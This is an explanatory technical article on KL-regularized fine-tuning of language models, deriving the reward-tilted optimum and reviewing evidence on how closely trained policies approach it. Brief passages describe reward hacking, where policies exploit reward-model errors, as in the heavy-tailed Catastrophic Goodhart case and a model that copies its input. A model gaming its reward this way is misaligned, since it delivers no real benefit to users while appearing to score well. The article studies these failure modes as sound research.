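# Whether KL-regularized fine-tuned language models behave like reward-tilted reference distributions

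## What is a reward-tilted reference distribution?

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response, so for any prompt the model defines a probability distribution over possible responses. Developers first train the model to imitate text, then often fine-tune it with reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of responses that earn a high reward. Reinforcement learning researchers call the distribution over responses to a prompt the model's policy.

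Developers often fine-tune a model to maximize reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, a fixed model that is usually the starting point of the fine-tuning. This problem has an exact solution, called the tilted optimum. It gives each response its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), where β is the weight on the penalty, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Compared with the reference policy, it shifts probability towards responses with higher reward.

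The formula describes the best possible policy, but a trained model may fall well short of it, because training takes a finite number of noisy steps and uses the same parameters for every prompt. The formula is still precise enough to test, and a good deal of theory relies on it, including an interpretation of fine-tuned models as boundedly rational agents.

### Rewards, divergence and β

The reward is a number assigned to a prompt and a response. In many systems it comes from a reward model, a second network trained on human choices. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) showed people four continuations of a text, asked them to pick the best, and fitted a network whose scores made those picks likely. Choices between two responses are now more common. The usual statistical model for these pairs is the Bradley–Terry model, in which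 the probability that a person prefers response a to response b is a logistic function of the difference between their rewards. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) also use this model in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*. Because the probability depends only on the difference, the comparisons don't determine which responses have a reward of zero.

A verifiable reward comes instead from a program that compares the final answer with a known one or runs tests on code, and usually returns 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The mathematics below is the same for both kinds of reward.

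The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard reason for the penalty, which is that a policy trained only on a learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. Ziegler and colleagues gave the same reason, among others. The penalty also rewards entropy (how spread out a distribution is). In their experiments on writing style, it was part of the task, because the labelers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

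The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same responses y,

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(y) · log[P(y) / Q(y)]

The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is the average of log(P/Q) over responses drawn from P, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise, and swapping P and Q generally changes its value. In training, P is the current policy and Q is the reference. Summing over all responses is infeasible, so training code estimates the divergence from samples. In the procedure that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, the policy generates a response, both models compute its log-probability, and the estimate is the policy's log-probability minus the reference's. Token-level implementations spread the KL penalty over the response's tokens and apply the reward at the end.

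The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence from the reference, in units of reward per nat. With β = 0.1, each additional nat of divergence must raise average reward by at least 0.1, or the objective falls. β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward, because doubling both leaves the best policy unchanged.

### The objective and its exact optimum

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. Write π for the policy, ρ for the reference policy and r(y) for the reward of response y. The objective is average reward minus the penalty:

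J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / ρ(y)]

Both sums are averages over π, so they combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) { log[π(y) / ρ(y)] − r(y)/β }

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the other logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log{ π(y) / [ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β)] }

This is nearly a KL divergence. The obstacle is that the terms in the denominator do not sum to 1. Call their sum Z, the partition function, and divide by it:

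Z = Σ ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β)

q(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Now q is a proper distribution, and it is the tilted optimum. Put Z·q(y) in the denominator. Because π sums to 1, log Z comes out of the sum as a constant, which leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π || q)

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals q. So q is the only policy that maximizes the objective, and the maximum is β log Z.

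Han and colleagues, who give this derivation in an appendix, subtract to get the shortfall of any other policy:

J(q) − J(π) = β KL(π || q)

With many prompts, the right-hand side is averaged over them. The identity is exact and holds for every policy, however it was obtained. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, reach the same identity for verifiable rewards. They also point out that the form of the optimum follows from the objective, not from the algorithm used to optimize it, such as PPO, GRPO or DPO.

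J is a linear function of the distance to the optimum, which is why *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) treats reward minus KL as a sensible measure for comparing training methods. J can be used to rank two runs with the same reward, reference and β even if Z is unknown. Calculating either run's absolute distance from the optimum requires Z, which is much harder to get.

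The other consequence is that when β is small, a nearly maximal objective is weak evidence that the policy resembles q. The shortfall in the objective is the policy's distance from q multiplied by β, so when β is 0.01, a policy can be 20 nats from q and fall only 0.2 units of reward short of the maximum.

### The odds formula

Z also drops out when one compares two responses to the same prompt. Dividing q(a) by q(b) and taking logarithms gives

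log[q(a) / q(b)] = log[ρ(a) / ρ(b)] + [r(a) − r(b)] / β

The log-odds of two responses under the optimum are their log-odds under the reference plus the reward difference over β. If the two rewards are equal, the last term is zero and the responses keep exactly the odds they had before fine-tuning. This is a sharp prediction. Suppose a reward model gives two phrasings of an answer the same score and the reference produces the first three times as often as the second. Then the optimum does so too, at every value of β. (With right-or-wrong rewards the same holds for any two correct answers.)

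Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt also leaves the distribution unchanged, because it depends only on the differences between rewards. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) bases a training method on the same cancellation. It expresses reward differences in terms of the policy's and the reference's probabilities, so it never has to compute Z.

### Four answers

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and rewards 0, 1, 1 and 2. The reference model gives the worst answer most often and rarely gives the best one. At β = 1, the tilt multiplies the probabilities by 1, e, e and e², which gives 0.500, 0.815, 0.408 and 0.369. Dividing these by their sum, Z = 2.093, gives the β = 1 column below. The other columns come from the same steps.

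| | Reward | Reference | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.08 | under 0.001 |
| Answer B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.34 | under 0.001 |
| Answer C | 1 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.17 | under 0.001 |
| Answer D | 2 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.42 | over 0.999 |
| Average reward | | 0.55 | 0.94 | 1.34 | 2.00 |
| KL to the reference (nats) | | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 2.99 |
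| Entropy (nats) | | 1.14 | 1.33 | 1.23 | 0.004 |

B and C have equal rewards, so B remains twice as likely as C in every column, including the last, where both probabilities are near zero.

The entropy row is surprising because the optimum at β = 1 is more spread out than the reference. The tilt moves probability from the reference's most likely answer to answers that had little. Entropy is still above its starting value at β = 0.5, and the distribution concentrates on D only when the penalty becomes very weak. If we reverse the rewards so that the reference's most likely answer is also the best, entropy at β = 1 falls from 1.14 to 0.77 nats. Under the formula, whether fine-tuning lowers entropy therefore depends on β and on how the rewards line up with what the reference model already tends to write.

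We can check the shortfall identity on the same numbers. At β = 1, the maximum of the objective is log 2.093, or 0.738. The reference has no KL penalty, so its score is its average reward, 0.55. The difference is 0.188, which matches the KL divergence from the reference to the optimum, 0.188 nats, computed by summing the log-ratios term by term. A policy that always gave D, the best answer, would get a reward of 2 and a penalty of log 20, about 3.00. Its score would be −1.00, so with β this large it would do worse than the untrained reference.

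People often use much smaller values of β. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward to have variance 1 over prompts and responses from the reference model, and set β to 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. If one response's reward is one unit higher than another's, the odds formula multiplies its odds against the other by e¹⁰, about 22,000, in the first case and by roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ in the second. The optimum can then be very far from the reference, and a policy that has moved only a few nats from the reference may still be far from the optimum.

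### What the formula takes for granted

Z must be finite. A cap on response length guarantees this because it leaves only finitely many possible responses. An upper bound on the reward also guarantees it. Ordinary training setups meet the requirement without special changes.

The more serious assumption is that the policy can set its probabilities freely. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) states this condition as a requirement that the policy be flexible enough to count as an arbitrary function. A neural network has a limited number of parameters and uses all of them for every prompt, so raising one response's probability changes the probabilities of others. The shortfall identity still holds, since it applies to any policy the network can express. The best reachable policy is therefore the one with the smallest average KL divergence to q, but that divergence may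 be well above zero.

The reference also limits which responses the policy can produce. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, points out that a response with zero probability under the reference also has zero probability at the optimum. Language models almost never assign exactly zero probability, so in practice the reference rarely rules a response out, but a less likely response needs a higher reward to reach the same probability. A response with reference probability e⁻⁵⁰ needs a reward lead of 50β to become as likely as one that the reference writes almost always. At β = 0.01 that lead is only 0.5, so the optimum may favour a response that training is very unlikely to sample.

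The reward-tilted distribution is a fixed target only if the reference, the reward and β all stay fixed. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model but can also be an earlier checkpoint from the same kind of training. Resetting the reference compounds the tilt. If a policy reaches the optimum, becomes the new reference and is then optimized fully again with the same reward and β, the exponent doubles, which is equivalent to halving β. In some runs, Ziegler and colleagues continually adjusted β to hold the divergence near a chosen value, because runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference. In others, they retrained the reward model during fine-tuning. To compare such policies fairly with the formula, one has to specify which reward and β define the optimum.

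The formula applies to one prompt at a time. Tan and Hong require probabilities to sum to 1 separately for each prompt, so Z differs between prompts. Probability therefore never moves from a hard prompt to an easy one, and the policy stays the same on a prompt where every response scores equally well.

The formula describes the policy sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Users often sample at lower temperatures, which favour likely tokens more. In the four-answer example, drawing a single answer at temperature 0.7 would change the 2:1 odds between B and C to about 2.7:1, and an observer could mistake this for an effect of training. Ziegler and colleagues avoided this problem by building the lower temperature into the reference model before fine-tuning, so that they could both train and sample at temperature 1.

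### Where the objective came from

The objective predates its use on language models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) took it from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent seeks reward while staying close to a prior policy, and which they traced to work by Todorov in 2007. They applied it to small recurrent networks that generated melodies and molecules. The melody network had learned from real tunes, but the tunes it generated lacked structure. They wanted to add structure by using rules of music theory as a reward, without overwriting what the network had learned from data. So they froze a copy of the trained network and penalized divergence from it. Their objective was average reward divided by a constant c, minus the KL divergence. Multiplying it by c gives the objective above, with c as β.

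They also tried a simpler version, which added the frozen copy's log-probability to the reward but left out the entropy term that completes the KL divergence. Without that term, which spreads probability across answers, the best policy is deterministic. In the four-answer example at β = 1, reward plus log-probability comes to −0.69, −0.20, −0.90 and −1.00, so the best policy always gives answer B.

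Ziegler and colleagues applied the objective to the 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2, with rewards learned from human choices. In one test they instead used a known reward, the output of a sentiment classifier, and wrote down the tilted optimum explicitly. They estimated its average reward by sampling many continuations from the reference and weighting each by exp(r/β), which is practical only while the optimum stays fairly close to the reference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) still uses the same objective.

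### The Bayesian reading

For several years most people treated the KL penalty as a practical safeguard. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argued that it changes what kind of problem fine-tuning is. They first consider the objective without the penalty. Average reward is highest when all the probability is on the best response, so a fully successful optimizer would leave a model that writes only that text, or only the tied texts if several are equally good. They call this distribution collapse. Better exploration or a better reward would not prevent it, because even a perfect reward is maximized by putting all the probability on the top-scoring responses.

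With the penalty, the maximizer is q, which has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference ρ is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood of the evidence, and q is the posterior. For their proof, Korbak and colleagues set β to 1. They make the likelihood an actual probability by introducing a yes-or-no variable for "optimality" and letting exp(r(y)) be the probability that response y gets a yes, which requires rewards of zero or less. If the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, the posterior is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

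The restriction on rewards matters little, because subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change q. If we subtract 2 in the four-answer example, the answers have likelihoods 0.14, 0.37, 0.37 and 1 at β = 1. If we then draw answers from the reference model and keep each with probability equal to its likelihood, we keep about 28% of them, and their distribution is exactly the β = 1 column of the table. At β = 0.1 we keep about 5%, nearly all of them answer D. So in principle we can sample from the tilted optimum without any training, though for real responses the share we keep may be too small for this to be practical.

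Training approximates the posterior q. When β is 1, the objective J equals log Z minus KL(π || q), so it is a lower bound on log Z, the log-probability of the evidence, and raising J brings π closer to q. Statisticians call this variational inference. Korbak and colleagues use it to separate modelling, which is choosing a target distribution, from inference, which is trying to reach it. A fine-tuned model can perform poorly because the target was wrong or because training did not reach it, and the two problems have different remedies.

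They go further and conclude that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that maximizing reward without a divergence term makes the model degenerate, while minimizing the forward divergence, KL(q || π), which is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets comparable results. They infer that the divergence is responsible for the good results. This argument is persuasive only for someone who wants a distribution. They concede in a footnote that in translation one may care only about the single best output, but reply that a full distribution still lets one measure the model's uncertainty and often leads to better outputs than the single most probable one.

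The penalty also protects diversity less than the argument suggests. In the four-answer example, the optimum at β = 0.1 is a valid posterior, but it gives one answer more than 99.9% of the time. The evidence is also not an observation in the usual sense, because the developer picks β, and halving it has the same effect as observing the same evidence twice. Korbak and colleagues say that their account offers limited guidance on such settings. They also say it does not explain why, in earlier experiments, average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model.

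*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts the mathematical result but questions how much of practice it covers. On the evidence then available, explicit KL penalties often made little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen divergence. That evidence concerned learned rewards and predates the spread of verifiable ones. Early stopping and PPO's limit on each update also restrain the policy, but the formal result does not extend to either. A run stopped at 10 nats has no β of its own, but one can find the β whose optimal policy is also 10 nats from the reference and compare the two policies' rewards.

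## How close do trained models come when the distance can be measured?

Almost any policy is the tilted optimum of some reward. If a policy π gives every response a positive probability, then for any β we can define the reward r(y) = β·log[π(y)/ρ(y)], where ρ is the reference distribution. Then exp(r(y)/β) equals π(y)/ρ(y), and multiplying it by ρ(y) gives π(y), with the normalizing constant Z equal to 1. This works however well or badly training went. The claim that a fine-tuned model is a reward-tilted version of its reference is therefore trivial unless the reward and β are fixed independently of the trained model.

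In the four-answer example, B and C have equal rewards, so the optimum keeps their 2:1 odds from the reference model at every β. Suppose training instead produces a policy that gives each answer a probability of 0.25. That policy can't be the optimum for the actual rewards at any β, although at β = 1 it is the optimum for rewards of −0.69, −0.18, 0.51 and 1.61.

If we know the reward but not β, we can partially test the formula by plotting log[π(y)/ρ(y)] against the reward for many responses to one prompt. At the optimum, the points lie on a straight line with slope 1/β, so any scatter around the line is a departure from the formula, whatever β is. Measuring the distance to the optimum requires the reference's probabilities, the reward of any response the policy might write, and β. Developers of the largest commercial models rarely release all of these, so the direct evidence comes mostly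 from small or open models.

### Estimating the partition function

The distance has two versions. Reverse KL runs from the policy to the optimum and forward KL from the optimum to the policy. Writing E_π for an average over responses drawn from π, they are

KL(π || q) = E_π[ log π(y) − log ρ(y) − r(y)/β ] + log Z

KL(q || π) = E_q[ log ρ(y) + r(y)/β − log π(y) ] − log Z

Estimating the KL divergence between the trained policy and the optimum in either direction requires log Z, the log of the optimum's normalizing constant. Reverse KL also requires samples from the trained policy, which are easy to get, while forward KL requires samples from the optimum, which usually aren't.

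Z is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10⁷⁰ responses of 15 tokens, which is too many to sum. Z is also the average of exp(r/β) over responses from the reference, so it can be estimated by sampling responses and averaging. That estimate is unbiased but can be useless, because most of the sum may come from responses that the reference almost never produces. The number of samples needed grows roughly as the exponential of KL(q || ρ). If the optimum is 3 nats from the reference, a few hundred samples are enough. At 50 nats, the number needed is on the order of 5 × 10²¹.

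Rejection sampling draws responses from the reference model and keeps each with probability exp(r/β), after shifting the rewards so that none is above zero. The kept responses are exact samples from the optimum, and the fraction kept estimates Z for the shifted rewards. When Z is small, few responses are kept, so each sample takes many draws from the reference.

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) introduces a better way to estimate Z. The method grows K responses in parallel and uses "twist functions", networks that learn to predict how well a partial response will turn out. After each new token, it weights every partial response by how much that token improved the prediction. It then redraws K partial responses in proportion to the weights, which tends to duplicate promising ones and drop poor ones. At the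 last token, the true reward replaces the prediction. The product of the average weights from each step is an unbiased estimate of Z even if the twist functions are bad, although bad ones make it noisy.

Because the logarithm is concave, the average log of this estimate is at most log Z, which gives a lower bound. An upper bound requires one exact sample from the optimum. Zhao and colleagues place it among the K responses and keep its partial text through every redraw, which makes the average log of the estimate at least log Z. Both bounds tighten as K grows, and once they nearly meet, log Z is known well enough to measure a trained model's distance from the optimum in both directions.

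### PPO on three small tasks

Zhao and colleagues measured those distances for policies trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples responses from the current policy and updates it in limited steps towards the better ones. For comparison, they trained policies with distributional policy gradient (DPG), which minimizes forward KL instead of reverse KL. They also tested proposals built from their own contrastively learned twist functions.

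In each task, the target was the reference distribution multiplied by a probability. In the notation used here, the reward is the log of that probability and β is 1. For toxic stories, the reference was TinyStories-33M, a 33-million-parameter model of simple children's stories, and the probability was a classifier's estimate that the text was toxic. For one-star reviews, the reference was GPT-2 Medium continuing "I bought this", and the classifier was trained on Amazon reviews. The infilling task used TinyStories again. The policy had to write 15 tokens that would lead into 10 given ones, and the probability was what the reference assigned to those 10 tokens. Exact samples are easy to get for infilling, because when the reference writes 25 tokens, the first 15 are an exact draw from the optimum given the last 10.

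| Reverse KL / forward KL, in nats | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.37 / 14.07 |
| DPG (forward KL) | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.27 / 4.90 |
| Contrastive twists | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.93 / 8.87 |

On the two classifier tasks, PPO ended about one nat from the target, which is close for a distribution over whole texts but not a match. A reverse KL of 0.98 means PPO gives the responses it writes about 2.7 times the probability the target does, on geometric average. PPO's figures for the review task are uncertain by 0.31 nats for reverse KL and 0.20 for forward KL.

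On infilling, PPO was far from the optimum in both forward and reverse KL. DPG's forward KL was 9 nats lower, as expected, since DPG minimizes forward KL. But its reverse KL was also 6 nats lower, even though PPO minimizes reverse KL. By the shortfall identity, at β = 1, DPG's average reward minus KL was therefore about 6 units higher. Since DPG found a much better policy by PPO's own objective, the limits of the network can't explain all of PPO's distance from the optimum.

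The reason for the rest is less clear. DPG trained on exact samples from the target here, while PPO learned only from its own responses, and Zhao and colleagues think this probably explains DPG's lead. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the divergence's direction from that of the training data's quality. Infilling also has a different target for each continuation, with results averaged over 2,000 of them, whereas the classifier tasks each used one prompt. In that respect, infilling is the task most like ordinary fine-tuning, where one set of parameters has to handle many prompts.

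All three targets have β = 1, which tilts the reference distribution only mildly. Zhao and colleagues also trained twist functions for a toxicity target with β = 0.1, but they had no exact samples from it, so they could neither compute the upper bound nor estimate forward KL. The two-sided measurement is therefore available where the optimum is fairly easy to reach, and it gets harder at the values of β that developers often use. The models were also very small, even for 2024.

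### Uneven random numbers

A test with only about a hundred possible answers avoids the need to estimate Z. In *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) prompted an instruction-tuned version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, for a random integer drawn uniformly between 0 and 100. Its answers were very uneven, with a KL divergence of 3.37 nats from the uniform distribution. If that divergence is an average over the model's own answers, they were about as unpredictable as a uniform choice among three or four numbers.

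Hu and colleagues then fine-tuned the model with PPO, rewarding valid numbers and penalizing everything else. Most outputs became valid, but the distribution stayed highly skewed. They instead got the divergence from uniform down to 0.0000975 nats with a GFlowNet (generative flow network) objective, which trains a policy to produce each response with probability proportional to its reward.

Even if PPO had reached the tilted optimum, its answers would still be skewed. If all valid numbers earn the same reward, the odds formula keeps their relative probabilities exactly as they were in the reference. Hu and colleagues present the skew as a limitation of reward-maximizing methods, and make the related point that equal rewards for valid numbers give an expected gradient of zero. PPO removed the invalid answers and left the skew among the valid ones, which roughly matches the formula's prediction,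 although the experiment doesn't test whether the ratios stayed exactly the same.

The GFlowNet result was close to uniform because the target was different. For the uniform distribution to be the tilted optimum, the reward would have to be −β·log ρ(y), which is higher for numbers the reference rarely gives. The test does show that a 6-billion-parameter network can match a prescribed distribution almost perfectly on one prompt with about a hundred answers, so when a policy misses a target this simple, the cause is its training rather than its capacity.

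### Imitating other values of β

The formula also predicts how models trained with different values of β should be related. Let q_β be the optimum at β. The ratio q_β(y)/ρ(y) is proportional to exp(r/β), so raising it to a power λ gives exp(λr/β), the tilt for a penalty of β/λ. Hence

q_{β/λ}(y) ∝ ρ(y) · [q_β(y)/ρ(y)]^λ

The reward no longer appears. In the four-answer example, squaring the ratios in the β = 1 column, multiplying by the reference and rescaling gives 0.08, 0.34, 0.17 and 0.42, the values in the β = 0.5 column.

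Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, used this relation to try out values of β without retraining. Applying it to whole responses would again require a sum over all possible responses, so they apply it one token at a time. At each position they multiply the tuned model's logits (the raw scores a model converts into next-token probabilities) by λ and the reference's by 1 − λ, add them, and sample from the result. Setting λ to 0 gives the reference, 1 gives the tuned model, and anything above 1 extrapolates to a weaker penalty than the one used in training.

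Working token by token changes the answer, because the formula applies to whole responses. Suppose the reference picks a or b as the first token with equal probability. After a, the reward is always 1. After b, it is 2 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. The optimum at β = 1 picks b 46% of the time. At β = 0.2 it picks b 97% of the time, because the penalty is so weak that the chance of a reward of 2 matters most. Token-by-token mixing with λ = 5 picks b only 29% of the time, so it moves in the wrong direction. The mixture raises the average of exp(r/β) after each token to the power λ, but it should instead average exp(λr/β). When λ is above 1, this undervalues tokens that lead to a wide range of rewards.

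The approximation worked much better in practice than this example suggests. Liu and colleagues first used PPO with β = 0.1 to train T5-small to summarize news articles, with a reward of 0 for summaries of 40 to 50 tokens and −1 for all others. They then compared mixtures with models retrained at other values of β. The mixtures and retrained models had similar average rewards and length distributions. Next they trained the larger T5-Large to summarize Reddit posts, using a learned reward, and used PaLM 2 to judge summaries of 1,000 posts. The win rates of mixtures and retrained models generally agreed from β = 0.2 down to β = 0.01, including the extrapolated values.

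This is some evidence that training at different values of β produces policies related roughly as the formula predicts, but weak evidence that any of them reached its optimum. Lengths and win rates are coarse summaries of a distribution, and Liu and colleagues expected performance only to correlate. The test also can't detect a consistent error in β. If every run ended at the tilted policy for 3β instead of β, mixing would predict the retrained models just as well.

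Large extrapolations degraded the text. Zephyr-7b, an open chat model, became incoherent at high λ. In a task of rewriting arguments in plain prose, a PaLM 2 model copied its input and lost coherence at λ = 5. Liu and colleagues regard the copying as exploitation of the reward, which a true optimum at small β could also show. The incoherence may instead come from accidental differences between the tuned model and the reference, which the mixture magnifies. At λ = 10, the mixture is ten times the tuned model's logits minus nine times the reference's, so any such difference grows tenfold.

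Decoding this way also requires running both models, which roughly doubles time and memory. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) avoids this by training a single model to reproduce the mixture's next-token probabilities. Because the mixture is its target, the trained model also reproduces any error in the token-by-token approximation.

### How far from the reference should the optimum be?

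Most training runs report the KL divergence from the reference, and the formula predicts how large it should be. The optimum scores at least as well on the objective as the reference does, and the reference pays no penalty. So the optimum's gain in average reward must cover its penalty:

KL(q || ρ) ≤ (average reward under q − average reward under ρ) / β

We can be more exact if we know how rewards vary across the reference's responses to a prompt. Suppose the rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Multiplying a normal density by exp(r/β) raises its mean by σ²/β and leaves its standard deviation unchanged. The KL divergence between the shifted and original distributions is σ²/(2β²), half the bound. With σ = 1 and β = 0.1, the optimum is 50 nats from the reference and its average reward is 10 standard deviations higher. With β = 0.03, the distance is 556 nats.

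Ziegler and colleagues used these settings for summaries, but the calculation overstates the distance for their models. They scaled rewards by the variance across both prompts and responses, and only the variance between responses to the same prompt affects the distance. If that were half the total, the distance would be 25 nats instead of 50. The calculation also assumes that rewards stay normally distributed out to 10 standard deviations, which real rewards don't. A simpler sign that the models missed the optimum is that runs with different random seeds ended at different KL divergences. The optimum has only one KL divergence for a given reward, reference and β, so at most one of the runs can match it.

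In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set the KL penalty β to 0.001 and typically saw divergences below 100 nats. If rewards are normally distributed, the optimal policy's gain in reward is 2β times its KL divergence. A policy that was optimal for β = 0.001 at 100 nats would therefore have gained only 0.2 units of reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would prefer its responses to the original model's 55% of the time. Any run that improved the assistant more than that stopped well short of the point where the penalty would have held it back. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty probably had very little effect.

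The same arithmetic offers an explanation for the square-root pattern that Korbak and colleagues left unexplained and that Liu and colleagues trace to Bai and colleagues. For normal rewards, the optimum's gain is σ·√(2·KL), so the optima for different values of β lie exactly on a straight line when gain is plotted against √KL. A straight line alone doesn't show that training was optimal, because the slope must also be σ√2. A run with half that slope needs four times as much KL for the same gain.

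When the reward is verifiable and a fraction p of the reference's responses is correct, the optimum's KL divergence from the reference never exceeds log(1/p), however small β is, because the most the optimum can do is discard the wrong responses. That limit is 1.2 nats for a prompt the reference gets right 30% of the time, and 4.6 nats at 1%. A model 30 nats from its reference on the easier prompt has changed far more than maximizing the reward requires. With learned rewards, the usual worry is that the policy has moved less than the optimum, but with verifiable rewards it may just as easily have moved too far.

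### Best-of-n as a comparison

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference and returns the one with the highest reward. It involves no training, so it is a useful check on what training adds. If no two responses tie, its KL divergence from the reference is log n − (n − 1)/n. With normal rewards, we can compare it with the tilted optimum that has the same average reward:

| n | Reward gain (in σ) | KL of best-of-n | KL of the optimum with the same gain | β of that optimum, for σ = 1 |
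| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.84 | 1.56 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.91 | 5.25 | 0.31 |

Best-of-n is nearly as efficient as the optimum. Best-of-16 moves 1.84 nats from the reference, and the optimum gets the same reward by moving 1.56. A trained policy that needs 10 nats for that reward is much less efficient than best-of-n, which requires no training. But best-of-n is impractical for large shifts, since matching the optimum at β = 0.1 would require n to exceed 10²² under these assumptions.

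With right-or-wrong rewards and ties broken at random, best-of-n gives exactly the tilted optimum for some β on each prompt, because it raises the probability of a correct answer without changing the relative odds among the correct answers or among the incorrect ones. That β varies with the prompt. Best-of-4 matches β = 0.50 where the reference is right 30% of the time and β = 0.71 where it is right 1% of the time.

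A softer variant picks one of the n responses at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/β). Its distribution approaches the tilted optimum for the chosen β as n grows. Selecting from n reference samples can make a response at most n times as likely as before, so the KL divergence from the reference is at most log n, and an optimum 50 nats away is again out of reach. Zhao and colleagues used this kind of sampling to target stories that a classifier rated as over 99% likely to be toxic. Sampling whole stories from the reference generally produced none that qualified. Resampling partial stories with learned twist functions came close to the target with enough samples, and using those functions to guide the choice of each token as well required far fewer.

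### Heavy-tailed rewards

Under a normal distribution, extreme rewards become rare quickly enough that Z is finite for every β. For an exponential tail, where the chance of a reward above t falls as exp(−t/s), Z is finite only if β is larger than s. If the tail is heavier than any exponential, Z is infinite for every β and there is no tilted optimum.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out the consequences in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t² for large t, and a policy copies the reference 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise draws from the reference's responses with rewards above a million. Those responses have probability 10⁻¹² under the reference, so the KL divergence is at most 0.001 × log(10¹²), or 0.028 nats, yet the average reward rises by at least about 1,000. Raising the threshold and drawing these extreme responses less often can make the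 average reward grow without limit while the KL divergence shrinks to zero. If the extreme rewards are errors in the reward model, the policy is no more useful than the reference, and no choice of β prevents this.

A cap on length keeps Z finite, but a few unsampled responses may account for nearly all of it. An average over reference samples would then look stable until one of those responses was sampled, and every distance computed from that average would be wrong. Kwa and colleagues adapted a search method to look for extreme rewards in open reward models and found results consistent with light tails, but they warned that rewards from future sources might not have light tails.

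### Prompts outside training

All of these measurements concern prompts covered by the objective, which averages over training prompts. The objective has no term for other prompts, so every behaviour on them is equally optimal. Predicting behaviour there requires a further assumption. If those prompts earn no reward but still carry the KL penalty, the policy should match the reference on them. If the same reward applies everywhere, the policy should tilt towards higher reward on them too. Real networks share parameters between prompts and follow neither rule reliably.

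Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, studied how training a model toward one view affects its ability to take the opposite view. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each end of a cultural-value scale such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained models to prefer one end, then told them to answer according to each end in turn. They counted a question as steerable only if the model followed both instructions.

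Supervised fine-tuning on the favoured answers reduced steerability in Llama-3.1, an open model from Meta, from 88% to 0.9% of questions not included in the training. This method has no KL penalty, so the result doesn't test the formula, but it does show how far the effects of one-sided training can spread. DPO does have a β, and steerability in GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, depended on its value, staying above 80% at β = 2 but falling below 25% at β = 0.05.

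Dierking and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1 on learned rewards with β between 0.2 and 0.001. On multiple-choice questions, steerability fell at every β, and faster under weaker penalties, as one would expect if the tilt carried over to the new prompts. The pattern was different when the models answered in their own words. A judge model rated how well they followed the instructions on a seven-point scale where 4 means no effect. The untrained model scored 6.28. After training, the score was 5.38 at β = 0.001 but only 4.31 at β = 0.1, where the penalty was a hundred times stronger. The loss of steerability tracked the length of training rather than β.

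One reason may be that the penalty in these runs covered only the two listed answers. Dierking and colleagues rescaled the model's probabilities so that these two summed to 1, then computed both the reward and the KL term on them alone. The resulting objective is exact and takes little compute to optimize, but it doesn't penalize moving probability from the listed answers to anything else. A policy can therefore incur only a small penalty and still be far from its reference as a distribution over text. The untrained model put over 90% of its next-token probability on the two answer letters. After training at β = 0.1, the average was 13%.

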